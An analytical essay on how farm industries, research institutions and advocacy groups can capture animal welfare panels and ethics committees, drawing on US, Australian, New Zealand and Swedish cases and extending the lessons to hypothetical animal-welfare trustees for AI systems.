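Whoever nominates a panel's members can settle much of the outcome before the first meeting, without putting pressure on anyone. The title of a seat may be accurate but reveal little about the person in it, including who funds their work. In 2020 Frank Mitloehner, an animal scientist at the University of California, Davis, joined a California task force on carbon offsets as a representative of "scientists". Morris and Jacquet (2024), in *The animal agriculture industry, US universities, and the obstruction of climate understanding*, calculate from his CV that industry groups had provided about $5.5 million of his $12.1 million in research funding since 2002. The task force later recommended offset rules for feed additives that reduce cattle's methane. His membership may not have changed the result, since other members may have wanted the same thing.

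An industry can also influence what a panel is allowed to discuss. RSPCA Australia, an animal welfare charity and a party to the dispute, cites official documents on the drafting of new national poultry standards. They record that a New South Wales regulator met poultry industry leaders in October 2015, January 2016 and February 2016, before the official advisory group first met. One note says banning cages was "not the remit" of the group. Another says the egg industry was "reasonably happy with first draft", which suggests that its leaders had seen a draft before the group met.

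The Land's *DPI heads, welfare groups in a scramble over egg corruption claims* reports that Scott Hansen, the head of the state's department, said welfare groups had cherry-picked the documents and that a television report based on them left out crucial information. If the notes are a fair record, they show that the industry had early access and that someone wanted to keep a cage ban off the agenda. They don't establish whether the industry or the regulator came up with that idea, or whether the group would otherwise have supported a ban.

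### Who pays for the science

The best-documented case of industry funding concerns climate change, so applying it to animal welfare is an inference. In 2006 a United Nations report attributed 18% of global greenhouse gas emissions to livestock. Morris and Jacquet describe how the US beef industry paid Mitloehner to assess the report. He found a mistake in its comparison with transport, which counted emissions from every stage of producing meat but not from every stage of transport. One of the report's authors acknowledged the mistake but said the rest of the report was still correct. Much of the press nevertheless reported that cows were not to blame for climate change, and most of the coverage did not mention who had paid for the work.

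In 2018 Mitloehner became the founding director of the CLEAR Center at Davis, which communicates about livestock and the environment. The charitable arm of the American Feed Industry Association, a trade group, gave or promised $2.88 million of the centre's known funding of more than $3.7 million. It also hired a public relations firm to help name the centre, and described Mitloehner as "a neutral, credible, third-party voice". Twelve industry representatives reportedly sit on the advisory board, which the centre's website first mentioned in 2022, after a public records request. The centre says the feed group's support does not influence its research.

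These documents leave little doubt about what the industry wanted or that it acted, but its effect on policy is less certain. The feed association credited a paper by Mitloehner with helping to keep advice about eating less meat out of the 2015–2020 US dietary guidelines. But a trade association has a reason to exaggerate its successes to its paying members, and the guidelines might have been the same without the paper. The association also used the paper to support an attempt to ban the US armed forces from adopting "Meatless Mondays". The House of Representatives agreed to the ban, but the Senate's bill did not include it.

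Morris and Jacquet also wrote 20 yes-or-no questions about a researcher's links with industry, including grants, undisclosed funding and testimony to lawmakers. Mitloehner scored 19. Kimberly Stackhouse-Lawson, his former student and the director of a similar centre at Colorado State University, scored 15. The scores measure how close the links are but not their effect on anyone's conclusions, and there is no comparison group of researchers without industry money. Morris and Jacquet found no evidence that either scientist had denied climate change or played down its significance.

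Funding can distort a field even if every published result is true. Suppose egg companies pay for ten studies on preventing injuries in cages and none on how hard hens will work to get out. A trustee who reads all the research will learn a lot about how to improve cages but very little about whether hens should be kept in them. Checking each study for errors would not reveal this gap, so the trustee would also have to ask which studies nobody had paid for.

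### Farm records and future jobs

Much of the evidence about farm animals is on farms, and farmers decide who sees it. Ian Carter, a former chairman of the trade body New Zealand Pork, said in the NZ Herald that farrowing crates, which confine a sow while she gives birth and nurses, save "millions" of piglets a year worldwide. To check this, a researcher would need records of piglet deaths from farms with crates and farms without them. Producers could share the records only with researchers they trust, or release an average that conceals the worst farms. Even an honest farmer's records can mislead, because farmers tend to underestimate how many of their animals are lame. There is little published evidence that farm groups influence welfare bodies by controlling access to farms or their records, so this risk is plausible but not established.

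The movement of people between industry, universities and government is better documented. Beef trade groups supported Stackhouse-Lawson's doctoral research. She then worked for the National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the US arm of JBS, the world's largest meat company, before Colorado State hired her in 2020. She told a trade magazine that her days at the university were "not so different" from those at JBS. Three of Mitloehner's other former students took jobs at California's air pollution regulator.

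Morris and Jacquet document these moves but do not show that a bargain lay behind them, and employers have an ordinary reason to hire people who know the subject. The influence may be subtler, since a student who hopes for a career in livestock science can see which topics attract grants and which employers are hiring, and may choose a thesis accordingly. Cooling-off periods, which delay a move into industry, would not change an outlook formed years earlier.

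### What counts as practicable

Welfare rules often have to be "practicable", which can mean that farmers are physically able to make a change, that an average farm could afford it, or that it does not reduce profits. Stackhouse-Lawson told a US House subcommittee that measures to improve sustainability should go ahead only if they do not sacrifice "value chain profitability". Applied to animal welfare, that standard would rule out any improvement that made meat less profitable, however much it helped the animals.

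Australian agriculture departments seem to have drifted toward valuing animal welfare only as far as it helps productivity. Goodfellow (2016), in *Regulatory capture and the welfare of farm animals in Australia*, examined these departments, which both promote farming and protect farm animals. Governments can easily measure production and profit, but the public's concern for animals is vaguer, so the departments' system of rewards favours production. Goodfellow also interviewed state, territory and federal regulators for *Animal welfare regulation in the Australian agricultural sector* (2022), and concluded that the departments valued welfare in this limited way. On that view, giving a hen room to stretch her wings matters only if she lays more eggs as a result.

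Goodfellow considers this a strong case of capture. Carpenter and Moss would probably ask for more evidence that the industry caused it, because a department with two conflicting jobs could come to favor the easier one without any pressure from companies. The hens are no better off either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Stricter lobbying rules would do little if the problem arose because governments gave one department both jobs.

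The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic policy, supported part of Goodfellow's argument, although its task was to find regulations that burdened farmers unnecessarily. Its *Regulation of Australian Agriculture* (2016) concluded that the process for setting welfare standards undervalued the benefits of animal welfare to the community. It recommended a separate statutory agency that would use rigorous science and evidence of what the public values. According to Beef Central, the Red Meat Advisory Council, an industry group, replied that the commission had ignored serious efforts by farmers and governments and wanted to solve problems that did not exist.

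New Zealand provides clearer evidence of a rule that departed from the law's purpose. Regulations and a pig welfare code from 2018 allowed farmers to use farrowing crates and to confine sows in stalls for mating. The New Zealand Animal Law Association and the campaign group SAFE challenged them. In November 2020 the High Court ruled these provisions invalid because they were contrary to the purpose of the Animal Welfare Act, according to Franks Ogilvie's *Case Brief* (2020). Farmers Weekly (2020) reports that Justice Helen Cull found the rules had bypassed earlier changes to the law meant to phase out the crates and stalls. She directed the agriculture minister to consider new regulations to phase them out, but did not ban them.

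The National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee, which advises the minister, was also at fault. According to SAFE's *Wellington High Court finds farrowing crate minimum standards unlawful* (2020), the ruling relied on the committee's internal view that the crates were inconsistent with the Act. If so, more expertise about pigs would not have solved the problem, because the committee had already recognised the conflict and the standard still allowed the crates.

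The ruling provides much of the evidence needed for two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, because the Act states the public interest and the court found that policy had departed from it. It does not establish that pork producers caused the departure. The committee might have deferred to the minister, or worried about piglets or the cost to farmers. Letters or meeting notes might show the reason, but the court only had to decide whether the rules were lawful.

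The animals' lawyers could also use the committee's written view. When the committee reviewed the rules the following year, the law association warned that recommending to keep even short-term use of crates could lead to another legal challenge (NAWAC, *NZALA Position on Farrowing Crates and Mating Stalls*, 2021).

### The industry's case

Farmers know things that campaigners and officials don't. A pen that lets a sow move around may work in a trial but fail on a farm with different buildings, sows or staff, and she may then crush more of her piglets. The New Zealand Animal Law Association argues that better pens, nesting material and heated floors can reduce piglet deaths without crates. Farmers can help find out whether these measures work on ordinary farms, and a trustee who refused to hear from them could easily make the piglets' lives worse.

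Farmers and animals sometimes have the same interests. Farmers earn nothing from a piglet that dies, so a rule that saves piglets may help both, and the farmer's profit from it is not evidence of capture. Their interests conflict when an improvement for the animals costs money without raising output. For example, letting a sow satisfy her urge to build a nest may take space and labour without producing more piglets.

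Another objection is that strict rules move production elsewhere. The Productivity Commission notes that Australia exports about two-thirds of its agricultural output and most producers have to accept the international price. They can't charge more to cover the cost of a new barn. Mitloehner made a similar argument about emissions to Ireland's parliament in 2022, saying that if Irish farmers cut their herds, production would probably move to less efficient farms abroad. His funding is a reason to check the argument, but doesn't make it wrong.

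For animal welfare, the argument depends on how much production moves and what conditions are like in the new place. Suppose a rule improves life by an amount *g* for each hen that stays under it. A fraction *m* of production moves abroad, where each hen is worse off by *d* than hens were at home before the rule. If the total number of hens stays the same, the average change in welfare is:

(1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *d*

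The rule does more harm than good only if *m* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *d*). If *g* and *d* are equal, more than half of production would have to move for the rule to do net harm. If conditions abroad are as good as the old conditions at home, *d* is zero and the rule cannot reduce average welfare, though it will achieve less than its supporters hoped. Anyone who uses this objection should therefore estimate both how much production would move and how much worse the animals would fare abroad.

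These are good reasons to listen to farmers, but they don't show that farmers should have a vote. A panel can ask them for evidence, publish it and have them test a draft rule, while other people make the decision. It can also ask welfare groups to respond to the evidence.

### How farming interests could reach an AI

There is no documented case of a farming group capturing a trustee for animals in AI, so everything here is inference from the older cases. Stigler's theory suggests looking first where farm companies have the most at stake. They have little reason to care how a chatbot compares a pig with a wild boar, but much more reason to care about an AI that plans menus for a supermarket chain or controls the feed and ventilation in thousands of barns.

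Nomination would work much as it does for a government panel. An AI developer that knows nothing about pigs might ask a trade association or a livestock science department to suggest an expert. The developer may believe it has appointed an independent scientist. It should at least ask candidates who has funded their research and publish the answers.

Industry-funded science could reach a model even if no trustee read it, because models learn from text. A funded centre can publish many blog posts, explainers and press releases, and a model trained on them may repeat their claims without mentioning who paid. A farming group could also generate such documents in bulk, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did to promote concern for animals. The effect of their documents faded with further training, and the same might happen to a farming group's.

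Access to data may matter more for AI trustees than it has for older bodies. A developer that wants to build a farm-management system needs video, sensor readings and records of deaths from working farms. The farms could supply them on condition that nobody publishes injury rates or uses the data to build welfare tests. A trustee could then check how the system answers questions about pigs, but not what happens to the pigs in the barns it runs. To prevent this, the developer would have to secure the trustee's access before signing a contract with the farms.

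Farms would also be the system's customers, and their ratings could shape it without any lobbying. Suppose the system offers a manager two plans for a henhouse, one of which gives the hens more space but reduces output by 2%. If most managers rate that plan lower and the developer trains on their ratings, the system will learn to stop suggesting it. This would closely resemble what Goodfellow found in the Australian departments, where staff valued welfare for its contribution to production. It would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, since the managers never meant to change the AI's values. A trustee would still need to know how the developer used the ratings, and might ask the developer to train on a separate score for the hens' welfare as well.

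Few people understand both farm animals and AI, so a trustee's next employer could well be a farm technology company or the developer itself. A trustee on a short contract might avoid upsetting either. A developer could reduce that pressure by letting someone outside the company decide whether to renew the contract, but it could not remove the attraction of a better-paid job elsewhere.

An instruction to suggest welfare improvements "where practicable" would give great power to whoever defines "practicable". The trustees could first record what would be best for the animals, and other people could then estimate the cost. If the developer chose something worse for the animals, outsiders could see how much welfare it had given up and what cost it had avoided, as they could in New Zealand once the committee's own view of the crates became known.

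## Capture by the research institutions that use animals

A university that experiments on animals often runs the animal ethics committee that decides whether its experiments can go ahead. Farm companies, by contrast, have to influence a welfare panel from outside. In the United States, research institutions have their own committees, called Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees (IACUCs). Congress and the Public Health Service, a federal agency that funds medical research, made them compulsory in 1985, after exposés of abuse at several prominent laboratories.

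Members of the committees that review animal experiments are trustees for the animals, but many of them work alongside people who benefit when experiments are approved, since approved experiments bring grants, publications and promotions. Researchers have counted the seats on these committees, transcribed their meetings and had them review one another's decisions. This makes the committees the best-measured case of people deciding for animals inside an institution that benefits from the decision.

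### From application to vote

An American researcher starts by writing a protocol, a detailed plan of the experiment. The protocol has to justify the species and the number of animals and explain how the researcher will limit pain. It also has to follow the "3Rs": replacement (using something other than animals), reduction (using fewer) and refinement (making them suffer less).

The protocol goes first to an administrative office, where staff may check that it is complete and that the researchers have the right training. At many institutions, a vet then reviews the procedures, the drugs, the pain relief and the criteria for removing an animal from the experiment. *Everything about IACUC* (2016) recommends both checks because they can speed up approval. The checks also remove many problems before most committee members see the protocol.

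The full committee can then meet to discuss the protocol and decide by simple majority, but often it doesn't. According to *Institutional animal care and use committees*, most US institutions now let a single member approve a protocol. Under the federal rules, the chair picks that member, although anyone on the committee can ask for a full meeting instead. The rules also limit what reviewers can insist on. Researchers must consider alternatives to painful procedures but don't have to use them. They must assure the committee that they are not repeating earlier work, but the committee doesn't have to check.

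Sweden instead uses six regional committees, none of which belongs to a research institution, as Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Approved Ambiguities*. The researcher applies to one of them through a government website. A few members prepare the case, ask for missing information and recommend a decision. The whole committee then meets, usually in a district court, and votes to approve, reject or postpone. It normally has 40 working days to decide. It can refuse a project that already has funding.

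### Who holds the seats

The Public Health Service requires the committee to have at least five members, including a vet, a scientist with experience of animal research, a person whose main work is outside science, and someone with no ties to the institution. A five-member committee could be fairly balanced, but the rules set no upper limit on animal researchers, so an institution can add as many as it likes.

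Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, looked at what institutions had done with this freedom. They used public records requests to get the 2010 committee rosters of the 25 institutions with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Four rosters had too many gaps, which left 21. The average committee had 23 members:

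| Type of member | Average share | Seats out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal researchers | 66.8% | 15.4 |
| Veterinarians | 15.1% | 3.5 |
| People with no tie to the institution | 9.9% | 2.3 |
| Non-scientists employed by or tied to the institution | 8.3% | 1.9 |

On a committee of 23, the researchers could approve a protocol by about 15 votes to 8 even if every vet, non-scientist and outsider voted against them. Animal researchers also made up 92.6% of the chairs, which matters even more where the chair chooses one person to decide alone.

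The average size is a little misleading, because the University of Wisconsin–Madison's six committees are counted as one with 74 members. Without Wisconsin the average is about 20, but the researchers' share hardly changes. In the roster counts, researchers lacked a majority at only three institutions: Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center. All the vets at Stanford and Pennsylvania were also involved in animal research, and counting them with the researchers gives 8 of 11 seats at Stanford and 15 of 21 at Pennsylvania. The University of Alabama at Birmingham listed no outside member, though the rules require one.

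Goodman and Chandna worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which campaigns against animal experiments. That is a reason to check their interpretation, but the numbers come from forms that the institutions themselves filed with the government. The bigger limitation is that Hansen and colleagues didn't test whether committees with more researchers approve more protocols, or worse ones, though they suggested that others do so.

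The rosters therefore show an opportunity for capture, and members plausibly have a motive too. They usually discuss protocols face to face and vote openly. A researcher who criticises a colleague's experiment may later need that colleague's vote. Carpenter and Moss test for capture by asking whether an industry pushed a regulator away from the public interest, but a university has little need to push a committee whose members it appoints.

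### The same protocols, reviewed twice

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) reports the best-known experiment on these committees. A random sample of 50 US committees each sent in the last three protocols on animal behaviour they had reviewed, and another committee in the study reviewed each of the 150 again. The second committee could approve the protocol as written, approve it with conditions, ask for more information or reject it.

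The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. In most cases where one committee disapproved of a protocol, the other had approved it. *Reports and comments* in *Animal Welfare* (2001) adds that agreement was no better than chance, regardless of how severe the procedures were.

Hansen and colleagues report that the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols. Plous and Herzog also found that reviewers considered 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about why the study needed that kind and number of animals. Some accounts mistakenly give 61% as the approval rate. If the 98% applies to the same 150 protocols, at least 59% of them were approved by their own committee and found deficient by a reviewer. Only about three would have failed their own committee's review, too few for the experiment to show whether two committees would reject the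 same protocols.

Disagreement alone isn't evidence of capture, because a careless committee would be too strict about as often as too lenient. It is more suspicious that second opinions tended to be harsher, as one would expect if committees go easy on their colleagues. But there are innocent explanations. The second committee may not have been able to question the researcher, and it lost nothing by saying no. Plous and Herzog accepted that this harshness might explain part of the lack of agreement, though not all of it.

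*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that individual reviewers differed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except the pain that the animals would probably feel, the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria. Varga also describes an earlier study with a similar result. In 1989 the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave four invented protocols to 32 committees. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the animals should be used at all. So clear criteria can probably make trustees more consistent, at least on questions for which people can write them.

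### What members claim and what transcripts show

In one US survey that Varga covers, 98% of members believed that their committee advanced animal welfare. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and compared claims like this with records of what committees do.

Most members claimed to make sure that researchers used an appropriate number of animals. But transcripts and review forms showed that committees often skipped this question or treated it as a matter of statistics, without asking whether laboratories could share tissue or data. Members also claimed to search thoroughly for ways to replace animals, but the documents showed that committees raised replacement only occasionally and spent far more time on refinement. In one survey, members said that an applicant's reputation did not affect the quality of the review, but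 members in an interview study said they looked less closely at the science when they trusted the applicant.

These comparisons are weakened because the claims and the records mostly come from different committees. The survey about animal numbers and alternatives covered 768 members across the United States, whereas the transcripts cover 87 discussions at ten committees, which may have been unusually lax. Written decisions also leave out much of what people said. Still, the records show less diligence than the claims in every comparison, and people tend to overrate their own diligence.

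Researchers also counted who spoke in those 87 discussions. Scientists made most of the comments, but only because there were so many scientists. Per person, they spoke less than the other members, and the vets and chairs spoke most. The member who presented a protocol, usually a researcher, influenced the discussion by choosing which topics to raise. If the presenter didn't raise the question of whether an experiment was worth doing, and an outside member was too shy to ask, the committee might never discuss it.

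Two of Milford and colleagues' findings bear more directly on capture. Some members in a US survey had joined to make sure the committee didn't obstruct their own research. And because funding often comes before ethical review, reviewers may feel pressure to approve a project that has already won a grant. Committees discussed the harm to animals more often and in more detail than the benefits of the research, which they tended to take for granted. A committee that never questions the benefits will find it hard to conclude that an experiment isn't worth the harm, however closely it examines that harm, and can only ask researchers to reduce it.

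### Sweden and Australia

Hansen and colleagues point to two countries that reserve committee seats for lay people from outside the institution and for animal welfare experts. These members must make up a third of a committee in Australia and half in Sweden, not counting the Swedish chair and vice chair, who are lawyers with experience as judges. The other 12 seats in Sweden go to six lay members and six people from research, including technicians who look after the animals. A majority is eight of the 14 votes, so the research members need at least two votes from other members.

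That is a real check, but it doesn't give the animals half the votes. Political parties and animal welfare organisations choose the lay members, according to *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* (Ormandy and colleagues, 2019). Welfare organisations get no more than two of the 14 seats. The politically chosen members may be less sympathetic to animals than the scientists are. In one Swedish study that Milford and colleagues cite, these members felt more empathy for patients than for animals, researchers felt about equally for both, and technicians felt mainly for the animals. Adding technicians might therefore bring more concern for animals to a committee than adding politicians' nominees.

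*Reviewing the Review* (Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues, 2021) examined 18 Swedish cases from 2017. None of the written decisions contained an assessment of the 3Rs, and most lacked the legally required analysis of whether the benefits outweigh the harm. These findings are not encouraging, because Swedish decisions should be better than American ones if reserved seats make a large difference.

In the 2025 study, Jörgensen and colleagues drew a random sample of 44 applications that the committees had decided in 2020. The committees had approved all 44 for five years, the longest period available. Yet almost a third of the applications didn't mention harm to the animals in the main part of the form. Only five included clear criteria, for every procedure, for when an animal's suffering must end. Only one addressed how likely the project was to succeed. One applicant promised in the public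 summary that there would be no negative effects on the animals, though the experiment included invasive procedures and the committee had classed it as severe. Another applicant listed anaesthetising mice before a lethal procedure as a refinement, although that procedure is never allowed on conscious animals.

The application form was partly to blame because it didn't cover everything that the law requires. The Swedish authorities replaced it in 2023. Committee members may also have worked out the likely harm from the description of the procedures. But the committees could have postponed the applications until they received the missing information, and they didn't, even with six lay members.

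One reason may be that equal numbers don't give equal influence. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite evidence that scientists can dominate a discussion even when every group has the same number of seats, because they understand the science and the others usually don't. Workload makes this worse. The Swedish advocacy group Djurskyddet reports in *Problem med den djurförsöksetiska prövningen drabbar försöksdjuren* (2026) that members nominated by welfare organisations have an unreasonable amount to read, and that these members describe applications so long and complex that nobody can judge the suffering or the benefit. The group has an interest in saying so, but Jörgensen and colleagues independently noticed that many applications were too extensive to follow easily.

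It is hard to say whether approval rates differ. None of the 44 Swedish cases was rejected, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 7%. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) counts 3,725 rejections among 78,487 decisions in the EU and Norway from 2018 to 2022, or 4.7%. That is about twice the share that US committees failed to approve in Plous and Herzog's study, but the figures are about 20 years apart and countries differ in what they count as a rejection. The European figure also doesn't test the effect of lay seats, because European law requires committees to draw on certain kinds of expertise but doesn't require lay members. Comparable Australian figures are hard to find. A fair test would give the same protocols to committees with different memberships, and nobody seems to have done this.

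The Swedish Board of Agriculture (Jordbruksverket) has since updated its rules, in November 2025. *Statens jordbruksverks föreskrifter och allmänna råd om djurförsöksetisk prövning* (2025) normally requires equal numbers of lay and research members in the small groups that prepare cases. Every decision must give reasons and record any dissent. When the consequences of an experiment are very uncertain, the board advises committees to approve only a small pilot. These rules address several of the faults in the 2017 and 2020 cases, and the written reasons will make it easier to see whether committees weigh harm against benefit. But the rules also let the licence holder and the laboratory's own vets and experts attend the meeting and speak, without giving the same right to an outside advocate for the animals.

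### The defence of high approval rates

Defenders of the committees say that a working system would produce a 98% approval rate, an argument Azilagbetor and colleagues set out in detail. Researchers know the rules and don't waste months on a proposal that will fail. Funders have usually rejected the weakest projects already. Many institutions have animal welfare officers who help plan the experiment. The committee then sends a protocol back, sometimes more than once, until the researcher has fixed the problems. Researchers can also improve and resubmit a rejected project. As a result, the committee may have little reason to reject the protocols that reach a final vote.

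There is some evidence that committees improve the projects they approve. Varga describes a study of the minutes of Swedish committees from 1989 to 2000, in which 18.1% of the approved applications passed only after changes. Most of the changes were refinements, such as less painful methods. Some of the projects were up for renewal, so the committees were still finding improvements the second time. Approval rates don't measure benefits like these, such as an animal getting better pain relief because a committee insisted on it.

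Committees that review research on humans also approve almost everything, and few people conclude that medical researchers have captured them. As Azilagbetor and colleagues point out, though, a person can still refuse to take part in an approved study. The committee's decision is the last protection for a mouse, which can't refuse.

Azilagbetor and colleagues also worry that repeated changes can make a project of little value look acceptable. A committee might judge that an experiment would do more harm than good, then approve it after the researcher switches to a less painful method and the harm falls below the expected benefit. By the committee's own test, approval is right if somebody has estimated the benefit properly and checked that the change didn't reduce it. But the transcripts and the Swedish applications suggest that committees often accept the claimed benefit without checking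 it. If so, almost any experiment can pass once its methods are gentle enough, even if nobody will learn anything from it.

The approval rate can't show whether a committee is captured, because nobody knows how many proposals should be rejected. A rejection target wouldn't help either, since a committee could meet it by turning down good projects. A more useful measure would compare the first draft of each protocol with the approved version, and count the projects that researchers drop after an informal warning. A committee that improves a fifth of its protocols is doing some good, even if it never rejects one, and in Carpenter and Moss's terms it would be weakly captured at worst.

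The evidence suggests that these committees often reduce suffering within an experiment but seldom ask whether the experiment should happen. This suits the institution, which keeps its grants and gets better-run laboratories. Members may also sincerely believe that this is their job. Existing studies can't separate the two explanations.

### A committee inside an AI company

No AI developer is known to have a committee like this for animals, so applying these findings to AI developers is an inference. The obvious risk is that a developer would copy the American model, with its own staff filling most of the seats, one of them chairing the meetings, and the team that built a product presenting it for approval. If the review came just before release, the company would already have paid for development, just as researchers may already have a grant when the ethics committee meets. The committee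 might then improve how a farm-management system treats hens without asking whether the company should sell the system.

An outside majority would help, but Sweden's experience suggests it wouldn't be enough. The outsiders would also need time, their own technical staff and the power to postpone a decision until the company answers their questions. Otherwise they would depend on the company's engineers to explain what the model does, much as lay members depend on scientists.

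The committee also shouldn't hand its job to an AI trained on past decisions. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) argues that AI can help animal ethics committees only with standard wording and formatting. That may underrate current models, but even a more capable model would learn to approve nearly everything if it were trained to predict what committees decide.

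Two developers could easily use Plous and Herzog's method by removing the names from a sample of their committees' cases, swapping the cases and comparing the verdicts. For a fair comparison, both committees would get the same documents and be able to question the people behind each proposal. If the outside committee were still consistently stricter, the developers would have good reason to suspect that their own committees were lenient towards colleagues.

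## Capture by advocacy groups and their doctrines

A developer that wants trustees with no ties to farms or laboratories will probably turn to animal advocates. Many have spent years learning how animals live, and most earn nothing from using animals. But advocates belong to a movement with its own campaigns, donors and beliefs, so a panel of them can end up speaking for the movement instead of the animals. The worst outcome is ideological capture, in which trustees hold a doctrine so firmly that evidence about the animals no longer changes their conclusions.

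### How a panel comes to speak for a movement

Advocacy groups can capture the trustee role without anyone planning it. People who volunteer to speak for animals have usually thought about animals for years and already decided what should happen to them. When a developer asks an organisation to nominate someone, the organisation tends to choose a person who shares its views.

The groups working on AI and animals are few and closely connected. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, which announced the group's new Animal Welfare Alignment Team in 2026, lists only a handful of them. Sentient Futures trains newcomers, and Anima International's staff mentor some of those newcomers. Anima International also says it led the campaign that got animal welfare into the European Union's code of practice for AI. A developer that consulted three of these groups might wrongly assume that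 their opinions were independent.

Another project on the list, at New York University, began after employees of AI companies said they would take animal welfare tests from a respected university more seriously. Basing the project there is a sensible way to persuade developers to listen, and the researchers may be independent. But the American feed industry also wanted a credible third-party voice when it backed the CLEAR Center, so a developer should ask both the project and the center about their funding.

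Donors also influence what advocates do. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, the political theorist Laura Montanaro studies self-appointed representatives, who claim to speak for others without being elected or appointed by a government. She distinguishes the people they claim to represent from the people who can authorise them and hold them to account. The musician Bono, for example, claims to speak for Africans affected by poverty and disease, but seeks authorisation from the 7 million members of his organisation, ONE. Montanaro warns that these representatives' duties may shift toward their donors. Animals can't authorise anyone or hold them to account, so in their case the two groups never overlap. Donors may care sincerely about hens, but most of what they know comes from the charity, and a campaign to ban cages is easier to explain to them than a study of which housing causes the fewest injuries.

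Criticising an influential advocacy group can also become risky. The clearest example comes from human rights, in Rubenstein's *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014). Two Western groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write a section of a 2010 US law meant to stop the mineral trade from financing war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Congolese activists and outside academics had warned that mining companies would leave and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. Rubenstein thinks this largely happened, though ENOUGH disagrees. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil society leader, said local organisations were unhappy with the two groups but ready to work with them because they were "very influential". A scientist who depends on a few animal groups for grants and invitations might also hesitate to publish a result they dislike. This is an inference, because there is little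 direct evidence of animal groups punishing dissent.

### Claims that animals cannot dispute

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that representation starts when someone claims to represent others, whether or not anyone has voted. In his scheme, a maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is related to a referent. If a charity tells an AI company that it speaks for hens and that hens want to live outdoors, the charity is both maker and subject, and the company is the audience. The referent is the actual hens, and the object is the charity's picture of them as birds that want to live outdoors.

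Such pictures are always selective, but people can usually object to the way a representative describes them, which Saward calls "reading back". Hens can't, so the charity's picture of them can become less accurate without any hen objecting. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (Hyams, 2022) applies a test of hypothetical acceptance to future generations, who can't object either. The test asks whether they would accept the claim if they could. Using it for hens raises the same problem as Moret's squirrel, because a person still has to decide what a hen would accept.

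Many advocates deny that they represent anyone. In one survey Rubenstein cites, fewer than 10% of the international organisations studied claimed to speak for people or groups in poorer countries. The builders of an animal welfare test could similarly say that they only published questions. Rubenstein would judge them by how they use their power, whatever they call themselves. In her view, advocates misuse power if they seriously harm the basic interests of the people they want to help, or if they displace others with a better claim to speak. By that standard, an advocacy group shouldn't both write an AI company's principles on animals and choose the experts who review them, even if the principles are good.

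Public argument can restrain unelected advocates. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations published a report accusing Ghana's health insurance authority of greatly overstating how many people it covered. The authority attacked the report, but later changed its method and produced a much lower figure. Rubenstein thinks Oxfam had little power to impose its views, because Ghana's government and civil society could dispute them. Animals can't join such a dispute, so a panel that speaks for them needs human critics who can see its evidence.

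### A test for doctrine

One way to detect ideological capture is to ask whether a trustee's position would change if the evidence about the animals changed. Suppose a member of an AI panel wants the model to discourage people from keeping hens, because hens on farms suffer from injuries and disease. If good studies showed that hens stayed healthy and active on a certain kind of farm, that member should soften the advice for such farms. A member who rejected every such study without finding a fault in it would fail the test.

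Another member may object to keeping hens at all, believing that people have no right to use animals. This is a moral principle, and the panel should discuss it as one. It doesn't depend on how well the hens are doing, so the member need not give it up if they are doing well. The member becomes captured when they start using the principle to settle factual questions too, for example if they can't admit that one barn is better for hens than another.

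The test applies equally to a farmer who would think cages acceptable whatever scientists learned about hens. People can also easily pass it by lying or by deceiving themselves, since almost everyone believes they would follow the evidence. Members of animal ethics committees overrated their own diligence, and there is no reason to expect advocates to be different.

A panel could therefore ask members to write down, before a study begins, which results would change their minds. It could also have them judge a study's methods before they see its results, so that they can't raise their standards only for unwelcome findings. Neither method appears to have a track record with animal trustees. A simpler check would be to look for times a member has publicly changed position, especially when the change was unpopular with their own side.

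### Where doctrines give opposite instructions

Animal advocates agree on a great deal, such as that beating a pig for fun is wrong. But on some practical questions their doctrines would have an AI do opposite things:

| Question for the AI | One doctrine's answer | An opposing answer | What evidence could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should a supermarket improve its egg supply? | Buy from farms where hens live better | Sell fewer eggs, and eventually none | How hens live on the better farms, and whether improvements delay the end of farming |
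| Should a park treat a disease that kills wild deer? | Yes, if this reduces suffering overall | No, leave wild animals alone | What happens to the deer, their food and their predators |
| Is it wrong to kill a contented pig painlessly? | Not if an equally contented pig replaces it | Yes, because the first pig loses its future | Very little, beyond what pigs feel and expect |

Research is least likely to settle the disagreement about killing. If only pleasure and suffering matter, a farmer who replaces each slaughtered pig with an equally happy one leaves total welfare unchanged. If each pig has its own interest in staying alive, the second pig's happiness does not make up for the first pig's death. Both sides could agree on every fact about pigs and still instruct the AI differently.

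Anima International openly admits such disagreements in the post in which it asks what an animal-aligned AI should aim for. It describes animal ethicists as "divided" or even "clueless" on whether some farmed animals have lives worth living, how much people should intervene in nature, and how to compare pigs with shrimps. The author then gives a personal credence, or degree of confidence, for each of six statements:

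| Statement | Credence |
|---|---|
| Treat sentient beings with compassion | 99.9% |
| Treat animals as sentient, and use the best evidence on their welfare ranges | 98% |
| Work to reduce suffering and increase happiness | 85% |
| Work to abolish slaughter for food, clothing and research | 70% |
| Welfare range rises less than proportionally with the number of neurons | 55% |
| Hens in battery cages have lives worth living | 10% |

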